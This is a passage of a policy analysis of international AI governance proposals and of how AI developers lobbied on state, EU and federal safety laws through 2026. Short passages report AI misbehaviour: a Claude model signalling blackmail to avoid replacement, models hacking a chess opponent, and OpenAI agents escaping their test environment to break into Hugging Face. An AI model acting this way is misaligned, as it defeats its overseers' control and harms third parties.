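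In a hypothetical case, treaties are ranked by strictness from 0 to 10. Northland's legislature would ratify anything up to 5. Southland's would accept anything from 3 to 8, because it sees no point in a weaker treaty. The negotiators can therefore settle anywhere from 3 to 5. If Northland's developer persuades a few legislators that strict rules would mainly help Southland, and Northland's limit falls to 4, the strictest possible treaty also falls to 4. If the limit falls to 2, there can be no treaty.

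The US Constitution makes this kind of lobbying easier. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block it even if all 100 vote. A developer that failed to stop an ordinary bill could still stop a treaty, and the same concentrated costs would give it a reason to try. Presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule by winning a simple majority in both houses of Congress, or by making an agreement on their own authority. But a president acting alone generally can't give a new rule the force of a statute, and the next president may drop the agreement.

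A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If Southland believes that Northland's legislature would reject anything above 3, it may have to settle for 3. Northland's government might therefore welcome loud complaints from its developer. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the government was constrained or only pretending to be.

Companies can also widen a win-set, the range of agreements a country would ratify. If a car maker could sell its AI-equipped cars abroad only after its government had ratified the treaty, it would have a reason to lobby for ratification. Trade conditions therefore create domestic support for a treaty as well as punishing countries that cheat.

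### What these theories predict

Governments that host leading developers are likely to resist giving an international body binding authority more than other governments do, because they would bear most of the compliance costs, expose the most valuable secrets and face the best-organised opposition at home. Suppose a third country, Westland, has no frontier developer but faces the same $20 billion risk as its neighbours. Joint rules would save it $20 billion a year at almost no cost, so it would probably want them to be strict. This prediction would be wrong if host countries pressed for binding inspections while countries like Westland held back. A host might still support a body it expected to control. The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in atomic technology, and a similar arrangement for AI would reduce the loss of sovereignty for the United States and China while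 increasing it for everyone else.

Firms should favour international rules once they face several different national ones. If three countries have separate rules that each cost a developer $20 million a year, replacing them with a common rule that costs $30 million a year would save it $30 million. If only one country regulates, the common rule would cost the developer $10 million more, and if none does, $30 million more. A developer should therefore become interested in international rules only after several governments have legislated, and lose interest if those governments start copying each other's laws. It should also insist that the international rule replace the national ones. This reasoning would not easily explain a developer that campaigned for strict international rules before any country had passed its own.

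Governments should delegate writing technical standards before they delegate enforcing them. They lack the expertise to write the standards themselves and would give up little sovereignty by delegating the work, and companies have a commercial reason to want common standards. Agreement on enforcement is harder because it involves secrets and security. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, likewise expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

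This last prediction could come true even if the theory is wrong, because a standard has to be written before anyone can enforce it. It was also partly true before anyone could use it as a test. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found that international bodies had begun work on AI standards, but that there was very little oversight or certification. Governments that had already agreed on a standard would provide better evidence. If they still refused to let anyone check compliance, a likely reason would be the loss of sovereignty. If they created inspectors soon afterwards, it would mean they mind that loss less than the theory predicts.

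### Three designs and what each would delegate

Proposals for an international AI body differ mainly in which powers they would move. The table compares three of them.

| Proposal | Who writes the standards | Who checks compliance | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | An international organisation | Possibly the same organisation | Member states |
| Trager and colleagues | An international organisation, with national regulators | National regulators check developers, and the organisation checks countries | Member states, partly by limiting trade |
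| Scholefield and colleagues | National AI safety institutes set the compute threshold and judge the risk | The institutes, private auditors and perhaps international inspectors | Member states, by pausing development |

All three proposals leave punishment to governments. None includes an international police force that could shut down a data centre against the host country's wishes.

#### A choice of functions

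Ho and colleagues, who include Snidal and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, start by listing eight functions that need doing internationally. Four concern the technology: safety research, agreement on opportunities and risks, building frontier systems, and giving more countries access to them. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

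They then group the functions into four possible institutions:

- A scientific commission would assess the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. It would delegate no rule-making at all, though governments might still try to influence its findings.
- A governance organisation would set standards, help countries follow them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A partnership between governments and companies would build or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that have none. Access could be a reward for accepting safety rules, but it might also spread dangerous technology.
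- A joint research project would give safety researchers computing power and access to models. It might also draw them away from the companies where they could do most good.

Only the governance organisation could become a source of mandatory standards, and its monitoring could be more or less intrusive. Members might report on themselves, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could instead check whether each country has adopted and enforces suitable laws, roughly as international aviation and shipping bodies do. The most intrusive option would be to find and inspect large data centres. A government could accept one level of monitoring without committing to the next.

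The strongest objection to this design is that it would be too slow. International standards take so long to negotiate that a developer might replace a model before a hundred governments agree on how to test it. Ho and colleagues note that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They suggest working with faster expert bodies, or letting a small group of frontier countries deal with urgent risks first. Either would probably help, but countries outside that group would be less willing to accept rules they had no part in writing.

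#### Certifying countries and limiting trade

Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than developers or models. To qualify, a country would need laws that met the international standard and a regulator able to enforce them. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries chips and other inputs.

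Their sketch of a national regime has three kinds of licence:

1. Any frontier model above a compute threshold would need one. Trager and colleagues give 10^24 operations as an example, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws.
2. So would any company training models with more than a set amount of compute.
3. Operators of large data centres, for instance those with more than 1,000 advanced chips, would need a licence too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

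Each country's regulator would deal with that country's developers, so foreign inspectors would not need to enter their laboratories. The international organisation would see how well each regulator worked, but much less of what the developers knew. Countries with valuable secrets to protect would therefore give up less sovereignty. Countries that couldn't afford a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, while keeping the power to punish those companies.

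To be certified, a country must adopt the trade limits itself. Punishing a cheat is usually a collective action problem among governments. Under this rule, punishment happens by default, and the collective action problem helps enforcement, because a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

But the strength of trade limits depends on which markets take part. If every large economy except the United States joined, members would have to give up American AI, including models that many of their businesses depend on, and they might well suffer more than the United States. They would be under pressure to make an exception, and other countries would ask for the same one. Trager and colleagues accept that the exit of one key market could start such a cascade. They suggest starting with a smaller club of like-minded countries, which would be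 easier to form but would leave out some of the developers that most need supervision.

The plan also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out military systems because agreement on them would take longer, which is reasonable, but a government could then avoid the rules for the systems it cares about most by moving them under its army or intelligence service. Import limits would also be harder to apply to model weights than to chips.

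#### A treaty with a trigger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, which would require testing and audits from the start but a pause in development only if a model posed an unacceptable risk. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and examine any model above it during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make sure the developer paused.

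Private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers were and report how much computing power each used. Governments could look for undeclared projects through customs records, electricity use and inspections. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential.

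The thresholds in the reviewed treaty proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The lowest is 100,000 times below the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The drafters did not have to get their proposals through a legislature, and the gap between their thresholds and those in the statutes gives some idea of how far outside Putnam's win-set the proposals may be.

The central difficulty is deciding when the evidence justifies a pause. Britain's safety institute says that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that they cannot easily prove danger either. A model that fails a biology test probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but a model that passes might not be able to either. He suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether the model really helps non-experts. Andrea Miotti and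 Akash Wasil would make developers prove that a model is safe, though they concede that nobody yet knows how to do this fully. Institutes that had to prove danger might never order a pause, but if developers had to prove safety, every model above the threshold might have to be paused. The treaty would need to specify how much evidence is enough, and governments would probably fight over that clause more than any other.

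National rivalry could also sway the institutes' decisions. The institute with the best access to a model will often be the one in the developer's own country, because other governments' staff may lack the necessary security clearance. An American institute might have to halt an American model while a Chinese competitor carried on, and a Chinese institute could face the same choice. Like Northland, each would be tempted to decide that the risk was acceptable. The institutes would therefore have to trust one another's findings, or let an international team repeat the most important tests.

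Scholefield and colleagues admit that people may support such a treaty only after AI has caused concrete harm. They recommend starting with compulsory incident reporting, so that the public sees evidence of harm once there is any. A government can require this reporting at home without waiting for other countries to sign a treaty.

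## Do developers oppose all binding rules, or only costly ones?

California, New York and Illinois required developers to report serious incidents without waiting for a treaty, and the European Union imposed wider duties. Because these laws differ so much in strictness, comparing how developers responded to each can help show whether they fight costly rules harder than cheap ones or oppose all binding rules equally.

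Two California bills by Senator Scott Wiener offer the closest comparison. SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025) dealt with largely the same companies and catastrophic risks, but SB 53 required much less.

### Two California bills, duty by duty

The table's SB 1047 column is based on the text that legislators sent to the governor (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). The SB 53 column is based on an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

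| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (enacted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | Test the model, keep records that let others repeat the tests, and add safeguards. No release if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remains | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of the risk assessments. No ban on release |
| **Audits** | An outside audit every year from 2026, with a redacted report for the public | None, though developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments |
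| **Shutdown** | Developers must be able to stop training and every copy they control | No such duty |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours, including some incidents that hurt nobody | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Most incidents count only if they do harm |
| **Liability** | The attorney general can sue for damages, including punitive damages | Civil penalties only |
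| **Penalties** | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most in who decides whether a developer has done enough. SB 1047 required reasonable care, so a developer could have followed its own safety plan fully and still broken the law because the plan was too weak. A court could have compared the plan with those of other companies that had similarly powerful models. Under SB 53, a weak plan is enough if the developer follows it.

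SB 1047's maximum fines were also far larger than SB 53's. If a model had cost $1 billion in computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, plus damages. But SB 53 is stricter in one way, because it lets California fine a developer merely for failing to publish a required document. SB 1047's fines for developers would have applied only if a violation did harm or created an imminent threat.

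In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described an even stricter version of SB 1047. From 2028, it would have banned developers from releasing a covered model without a certificate from an accredited auditor. This was the closest any of these bills came to requiring the kind of approval a new airliner needs. The version that passed instead required a yearly audit, which would have started two years sooner but could not have stopped a release by itself.

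Wiener made many other concessions that August. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener removed a new state division that would have overseen developers, the threat of perjury charges over false safety certificates, and fines for violations that put nobody in danger. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with a duty of "reasonable care". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* concludes that the new standard was probably less rigorous but more legally certain, because courts have applied it for hundreds of years.

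A few of the August changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have had to publish redacted safety plans and audit reports, and the state could have fined auditors who knowingly misrepresented what they found.

### Who opposed them

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports several companies' positions on SB 1047 before the August changes, and the committee's analysis of SB 53 lists that bill's supporters and opponents. The next table combines these sources with the companies' own letters and statements.

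| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Not on the register, and its position is disputed |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Not on the register |
| Meta | Had "concerns" | Not on the register, but called it a positive step after it passed |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, said California should probably pass it | Not on the register |
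| IBM | Opposed | Not on the register |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed, with a campaign website | Not on the register |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association | Opposed | Opposed |

Companies that were not on the register may still have opposed SB 1047. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to a trade association that did. Members don't always agree with their association, but membership lets a company oppose a bill without signing anything.

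Cost alone doesn't explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 very well. The company wrote its letter on 21 August, after Wiener had announced his concessions, and said little about what the bill would require it to do. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to state officials enforcing rules on biological and nuclear risks, but it could have made the same objection to a much milder state law.

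In the same letter, OpenAI said it supported federal regulation and named three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. One gave the federal AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another widened access to research computing, and the third dealt with AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have placed a safety duty on the company. In 2024, OpenAI therefore favoured regulation in general but opposed the one binding safety law it was likely to face.

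The trade associations' opposition softened much less than the bills did. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. A year later, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other associations thanked Wiener for improving SB 53, but they still considered a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, wanted 60 days to correct violations, and saw no need to send the state a summary of internal risks every three months.

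These would be small expenses for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Interest-group theory predicts that resistance will fall as a rule gets cheaper, and it did fall, but the associations were still far from accepting the rule. They may have expected legislators to tighten the law later, which is easier than passing a new one. The committee also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

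In the same letter, the groups complained that SB 53 left out small developers whose models could be just as dangerous. This looks like an attempt to raise an entry barrier, since the groups had previously warned about burdens on start-ups. But the California Chamber of Commerce said it had taken the same view of SB 1047, and the governor's expert advisers had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size.

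Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law required little that it wasn't already doing. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic said the bill would turn existing practices into legal duties and stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. Interest-group theory predicts this behavior from a company that already pays for precautions. However, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar policies, according to Anthropic, and none of them registered support. Low compliance costs may have been necessary to win a developer's support, but they clearly weren't sufficient.

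### Documented lobbying and inferred influence

Many groups lobbied on these bills, so a weaker final text does not show whose lobbying weakened it. The record is unusually clear for SB 53, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes that legislators made to answer opponents. Besides dropping the audits, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. The list shows that opponents won changes, but it does not identify which opponent asked for each one.

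One of these changes limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. A developer whose agents broke into another company's computers might well have had to report it under SB 1047, but might not have to under SB 53. In August 2026, after its own agents had done this, OpenAI asked California to require notice to the victims, which would fill a gap that the industry's opposition had probably helped to create.

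Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 is also fairly well documented. In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to remove or modify the state's broad powers to act before any harm had occurred, and in August he restricted the fines accordingly. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the version Anthropic had proposed and the original (Anthropic, 2024). Others had also asked for changes, so Anthropic may not deserve all the credit or blame. Its influence looks more like persuasion than regulatory capture, since it made its case in a letter that opponents could read and answer.

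It is much harder to establish why Newsom vetoed the bill. It had passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May, and developers could not stop it in the legislature, so the governor was their last chance. Newsom (2024) wrote that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California "may well" be justified in acting alone, especially if Congress did nothing.

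A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and also applies regardless of where a model is used, though its main duties fall only on companies with high revenue. His published objections can't fully explain why he treated the two bills differently. The industry's weaker opposition to SB 53 may have helped, but the evidence is circumstantial.

Another possible explanation is that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53 because he wanted expert advice first. He had said that regulation should follow the evidence, and after the veto he asked a group of academics to study the subject. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on it.

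The evidence had also changed. By 2025 the Assembly committee could cite an experiment in which a version of Anthropic's Claude, told that an engineer was about to replace it, signalled that it would blackmail him. In other tests, models that were losing at chess hacked their opponent.

But the experts' report does not explain the late cuts to SB 53. Legislators dropped the audits even though the report emphasised independent evaluation, and they raised the revenue threshold even though it warned against using a company's size to decide who is covered. The committee attributes both changes to the opposition.

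### New York, Illinois and two bills about auditors

New York repeated the pattern within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten act drops the ban and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but keeps a faster deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53's. OpenAI now counts the act among the laws it has supported.

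Illinois's SB 315 is a better test because it includes the outside audits that California had dropped. OpenAI endorsed the bill, though a developer that accepted only cheap rules should have resisted it more than SB 53. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reports that even Calvin, who had worked to pass SB 1047, was pleasantly surprised.

The Illinois audits may burden developers less than they seem to, because developers don't have to pass one before releasing a model, and a federal law might replace the state one before the first audits are due in 2028. But auditors will still see company records that California leaves private, so OpenAI agreed to something its industry had fought a year earlier. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says the company also supports independent audits in a Massachusetts bill.

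In September 2026 Lehane endorsed two California bills about the people who do such checks. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. The version introduced in 2025 would also have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, much as Dean Ball's scheme for private certifiers would. Lehane didn't mention this defence when he endorsed the bill that passed, but he said OpenAI would prefer federal law to require such assessments.

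AB 1405 regulates auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier version that required them to enrol with the state, pay a fee and provide details of their methods before carrying out a "covered audit", meaning an audit required by another state law. SB 53 requires no audits, so this version would not have made a frontier developer hire an auditor.

OpenAI's endorsements of SB 813 and AB 1405 are therefore weak evidence about whether it is willing to pay for safety. But the bills make it easier to introduce mandatory audits later, since legislators could no longer object that nobody knows who is qualified to do them.

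### Europe's stricter law and its optional code

The EU AI Act is by far the most expensive of these laws to break. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the largest models must also report serious incidents, in addition to their duties on testing, risk reduction and security. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

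The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to explain how developers could meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts, especially the copyright rules. xAI's choice is some evidence against the view that developers object most to safety rules, because the chapter it accepted covers catastrophic risks.

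The law had already passed when developers signed, so their only choice was how to comply, and their signatures don't show that they wanted it. Earlier that month Mistral had joined more than forty other European companies in asking the Commission for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on time.

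The companies later got part of what they wanted. In 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Commission said it delayed them because the harmonised standards companies needed were not ready. Outsiders cannot be sure how far the companies' request led to the delay. The main duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, so the delay did not release frontier developers from them.

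### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

OpenAI's public position has changed more than any other large developer's. In August 2025 it was still urging California to align its rules with national ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company also lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but Lehane says OpenAI has supported it. Both could be true if the support came after the bill passed.

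In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a federal framework that built on the state laws. In August, the company asked California to require developers to tighten their security and to monitor their models for break-ins during training and testing. On 9 September, Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned.

He says OpenAI changed its mind and now supports some bills it had not endorsed before, because models have recently become so much more capable. OpenAI was also asking for duties it knew were expensive. It told California that its own new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and had delayed its research.

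A cynic would answer that OpenAI had already paid for this work and would be glad to see its rivals do the same. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller developers. That seems unlikely while small developers are exempt from the costliest duties, as OpenAI wants. If the rules do protect OpenAI, it is more likely to be from other large developers that have spent less on monitoring.

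OpenAI's positions on regulating biological risks also raise doubts about the extent of the change. In 2024 it said the federal government was best placed to manage the risk of biological weapons, but in 2026 it endorsed AB 1864, a California bill meant to prevent AI-enabled biological threats. OpenAI may have sincerely changed its mind, but the bill's duties fall on companies that make DNA and the equipment for making it, so OpenAI would bear no compliance costs.

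Alternatively, OpenAI may still want a single national rule, as it did in 2024, but now expect to get it through the states. Politico reports that the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was foundering, so Lehane turned to state laws that developers could accept. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that the company's positions are consistent when viewed in terms of who gets to write the rules. She notes that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC that wants federal law to override state laws.

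OpenAI has always preferred federal rules, but there is less evidence that it wants weak ones. Its proposed framework includes common testing requirements and independent assessments, which go beyond what California and New York require. A federal law could be stricter than today's state laws and still suit developers if it stopped states from adding rules later. Lehane has said that harmonisation should not freeze the rules, which counts against the suspicion that OpenAI wants such a law, but his statement does not commit OpenAI to a particular bill. He wrote only that it expects to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

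Lehane's post describes a safety evaluation that OpenAI ran on its own Astra model before using it more widely inside the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* overstates his position by including mandatory safety evaluations before deployment among his requests. He does want developers to have to show that they have effective safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which could become almost as demanding if Congress wrote the requirement strictly.

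The third explanation is public pressure. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connects the September call to the incidents in which OpenAI's agents went rogue. Public pressure could explain the August request to California, which came about a month after one of the incidents, but the timing doesn't fit the June blueprint, which already contained the testing and assessment requirements that Lehane repeated in September. The incidents probably made OpenAI's calls for rules more urgent and specific, especially about monitoring, but they can't have started the change.

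Pressure from legislators had been building for longer. By June 2026 California and New York had binding laws and Illinois was close to having one. A company that can no longer prevent regulation has good reason to help write it, whatever its executives believe about the risks. That incentive and OpenAI's old preference for a national rule explain most of its behaviour in 2026. A change of belief may also have contributed, and would best explain why OpenAI asked for monitoring duties that no legislature was about to impose.

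### Cost or control

Developers accept some binding rules, but cost alone is a poor predictor of which ones. OpenAI reportedly lobbied against SB 53, which is cheap to comply with, and then endorsed the more expensive SB 315. Developers have most consistently resisted letting outsiders decide whether a model is safe enough to release, or how much its developer owes after a disaster. The SB 1047 certificate and the original RAISE Act would have limited developers' freedom to release a model, and SB 1047 would also have exposed them to large damages. None of these provisions became law. The duties that were enacted mostly require developers to disclose what they do, and the Illinois audits check whether developers keep their own promises.

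This pattern fits self-interest, because a blocked release or an unlimited lawsuit could cost a developer far more than paperwork. It fits principle almost as well, because a developer that sincerely thinks the science of testing is too immature would also accept disclosure but object to officials judging its models.

The best evidence that developers act on principle comes from Anthropic. It came to accept SB 1047 while the bill still allowed damages and banned unreasonably dangerous releases, and its own draft federal bill would let a judge halt a model in narrow circumstances. Neither position would benefit a company that only wanted to keep control. OpenAI has not gone as far. Lehane wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but his September post does not propose giving any official the power to stop it.

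These conclusions rest mainly on two companies. Google, Meta and xAI have left much of the public argument to trade associations or said little about individual bills, so their motives are harder to judge. Developers' motives would be clearer if Congress voted on a bill that let officials block a model's release based on tests the developers already use. A developer that objected only to immature science would have little reason to oppose such a bill.

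## Can political spending keep binding rules from passing?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no frontier safety law, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for one. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of that year's midterm elections. It is unclear whether this money stopped a safety law, because some of it came from people who wanted stricter rules, and the donors who wanted lighter ones also failed to get the federal law they sought, which would have overridden state laws.

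### Federal attempts before the summer of 2026

In September 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required AI companies to report their experiments to the federal government. The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*, which relays an investigation by The Lever, lists the donations that followed. Just before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) Nine days later Trump revoked Biden's AI policies. Several investors gave millions more over the following months, and in September 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. The administration formally withdrew the reporting rule that December.

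This sequence doesn't show that the donors bought the withdrawal. The rule would probably have been withdrawn anyway, because Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, about six months before Altman's company donated.

Republicans in Congress also tried to stop states from regulating AI by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once he had lost. Still, preemption failed on what was probably its easiest route through Congress. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), without success.

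Trump then acted alone. His December 2025 executive order created the task force to challenge state laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House also put pressure on Utah's legislature directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, had written a bill much like California's SB 53, and a House committee had approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House sent the leader of Utah's Senate a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Because this pressure consisted of a single letter, it doesn't appear in any spending total. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

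In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published Congress's first serious attempt at a compromise, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and could pay up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety requirements. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them.

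Safety groups objected to the preemption clause. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake", and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which barred new state duties in only three areas. It also contained a power that no state law has. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

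### The Hugging Face attack and the White House accord

In the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Several AI-enabled break-ins became public in 2026, including this one and the one at the Australian health website. Some people inside AI companies also gave warnings. The Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy.

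The attack gave legislators a specific harm to address. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed letting victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies that built or ran the agents. Trahan wrote a similar bill. Another House bill would have a federal agency write standards for using agents securely. Before the attack, most bills on frontier AI had focused on catastrophes that had not yet happened.

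CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that in September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Congress passed none. It had acted within months of the thalidomide scandal, but that scandal harmed thousands of children, while the immediate victim at Hugging Face was a company.

The administration responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. They promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. They also agreed to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that companies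 face no fines for breaking it.

The accord promises audits, which the laws of California and New York don't require, but a company can stop hiring auditors when the publicity fades. Critics of voluntary commitments would expect the accord to relieve the pressure for a law, and its date, five weeks before an election, fits that suspicion. Even so, members of both parties continued to work on binding bills.

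### What companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government have to report their spending every quarter. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, according to an Issue One analysis in WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for a small but growing part of the industry's lobbying. Together they spent about $2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, $3.17 million in the second (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*), and about $3.6 million in the third. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips they depend on, spent $2.15 million that quarter.

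Estimates of these three companies' lobbying spending in the third quarter differ. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts it at about $7.5 million, 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. It puts their spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. Infobae added up the companies' own declarations for the quarter and got $5.79 million. It attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. That makes the companies hard to compare with each other, but it doesn't obviously explain why the two totals for the same three companies differ. The lower figure is safer to rely on, and spending rose on either count.

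Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). On the lower count, that is slightly more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent combined.

These totals don't measure opposition to safety rules, because companies report which subjects they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each or which side they took. Anthropic's third-quarter list included children's online safety, chip exports and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's included safety oversight, copyright and antitrust protection for companies that share information. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that Nvidia also discussed 6G networks and quantum computing. Anthropic outspent OpenAI that quarter while asking for stricter rules, so a larger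 lobbying budget does not necessarily mean more resistance.

### Two election networks with opposite aims

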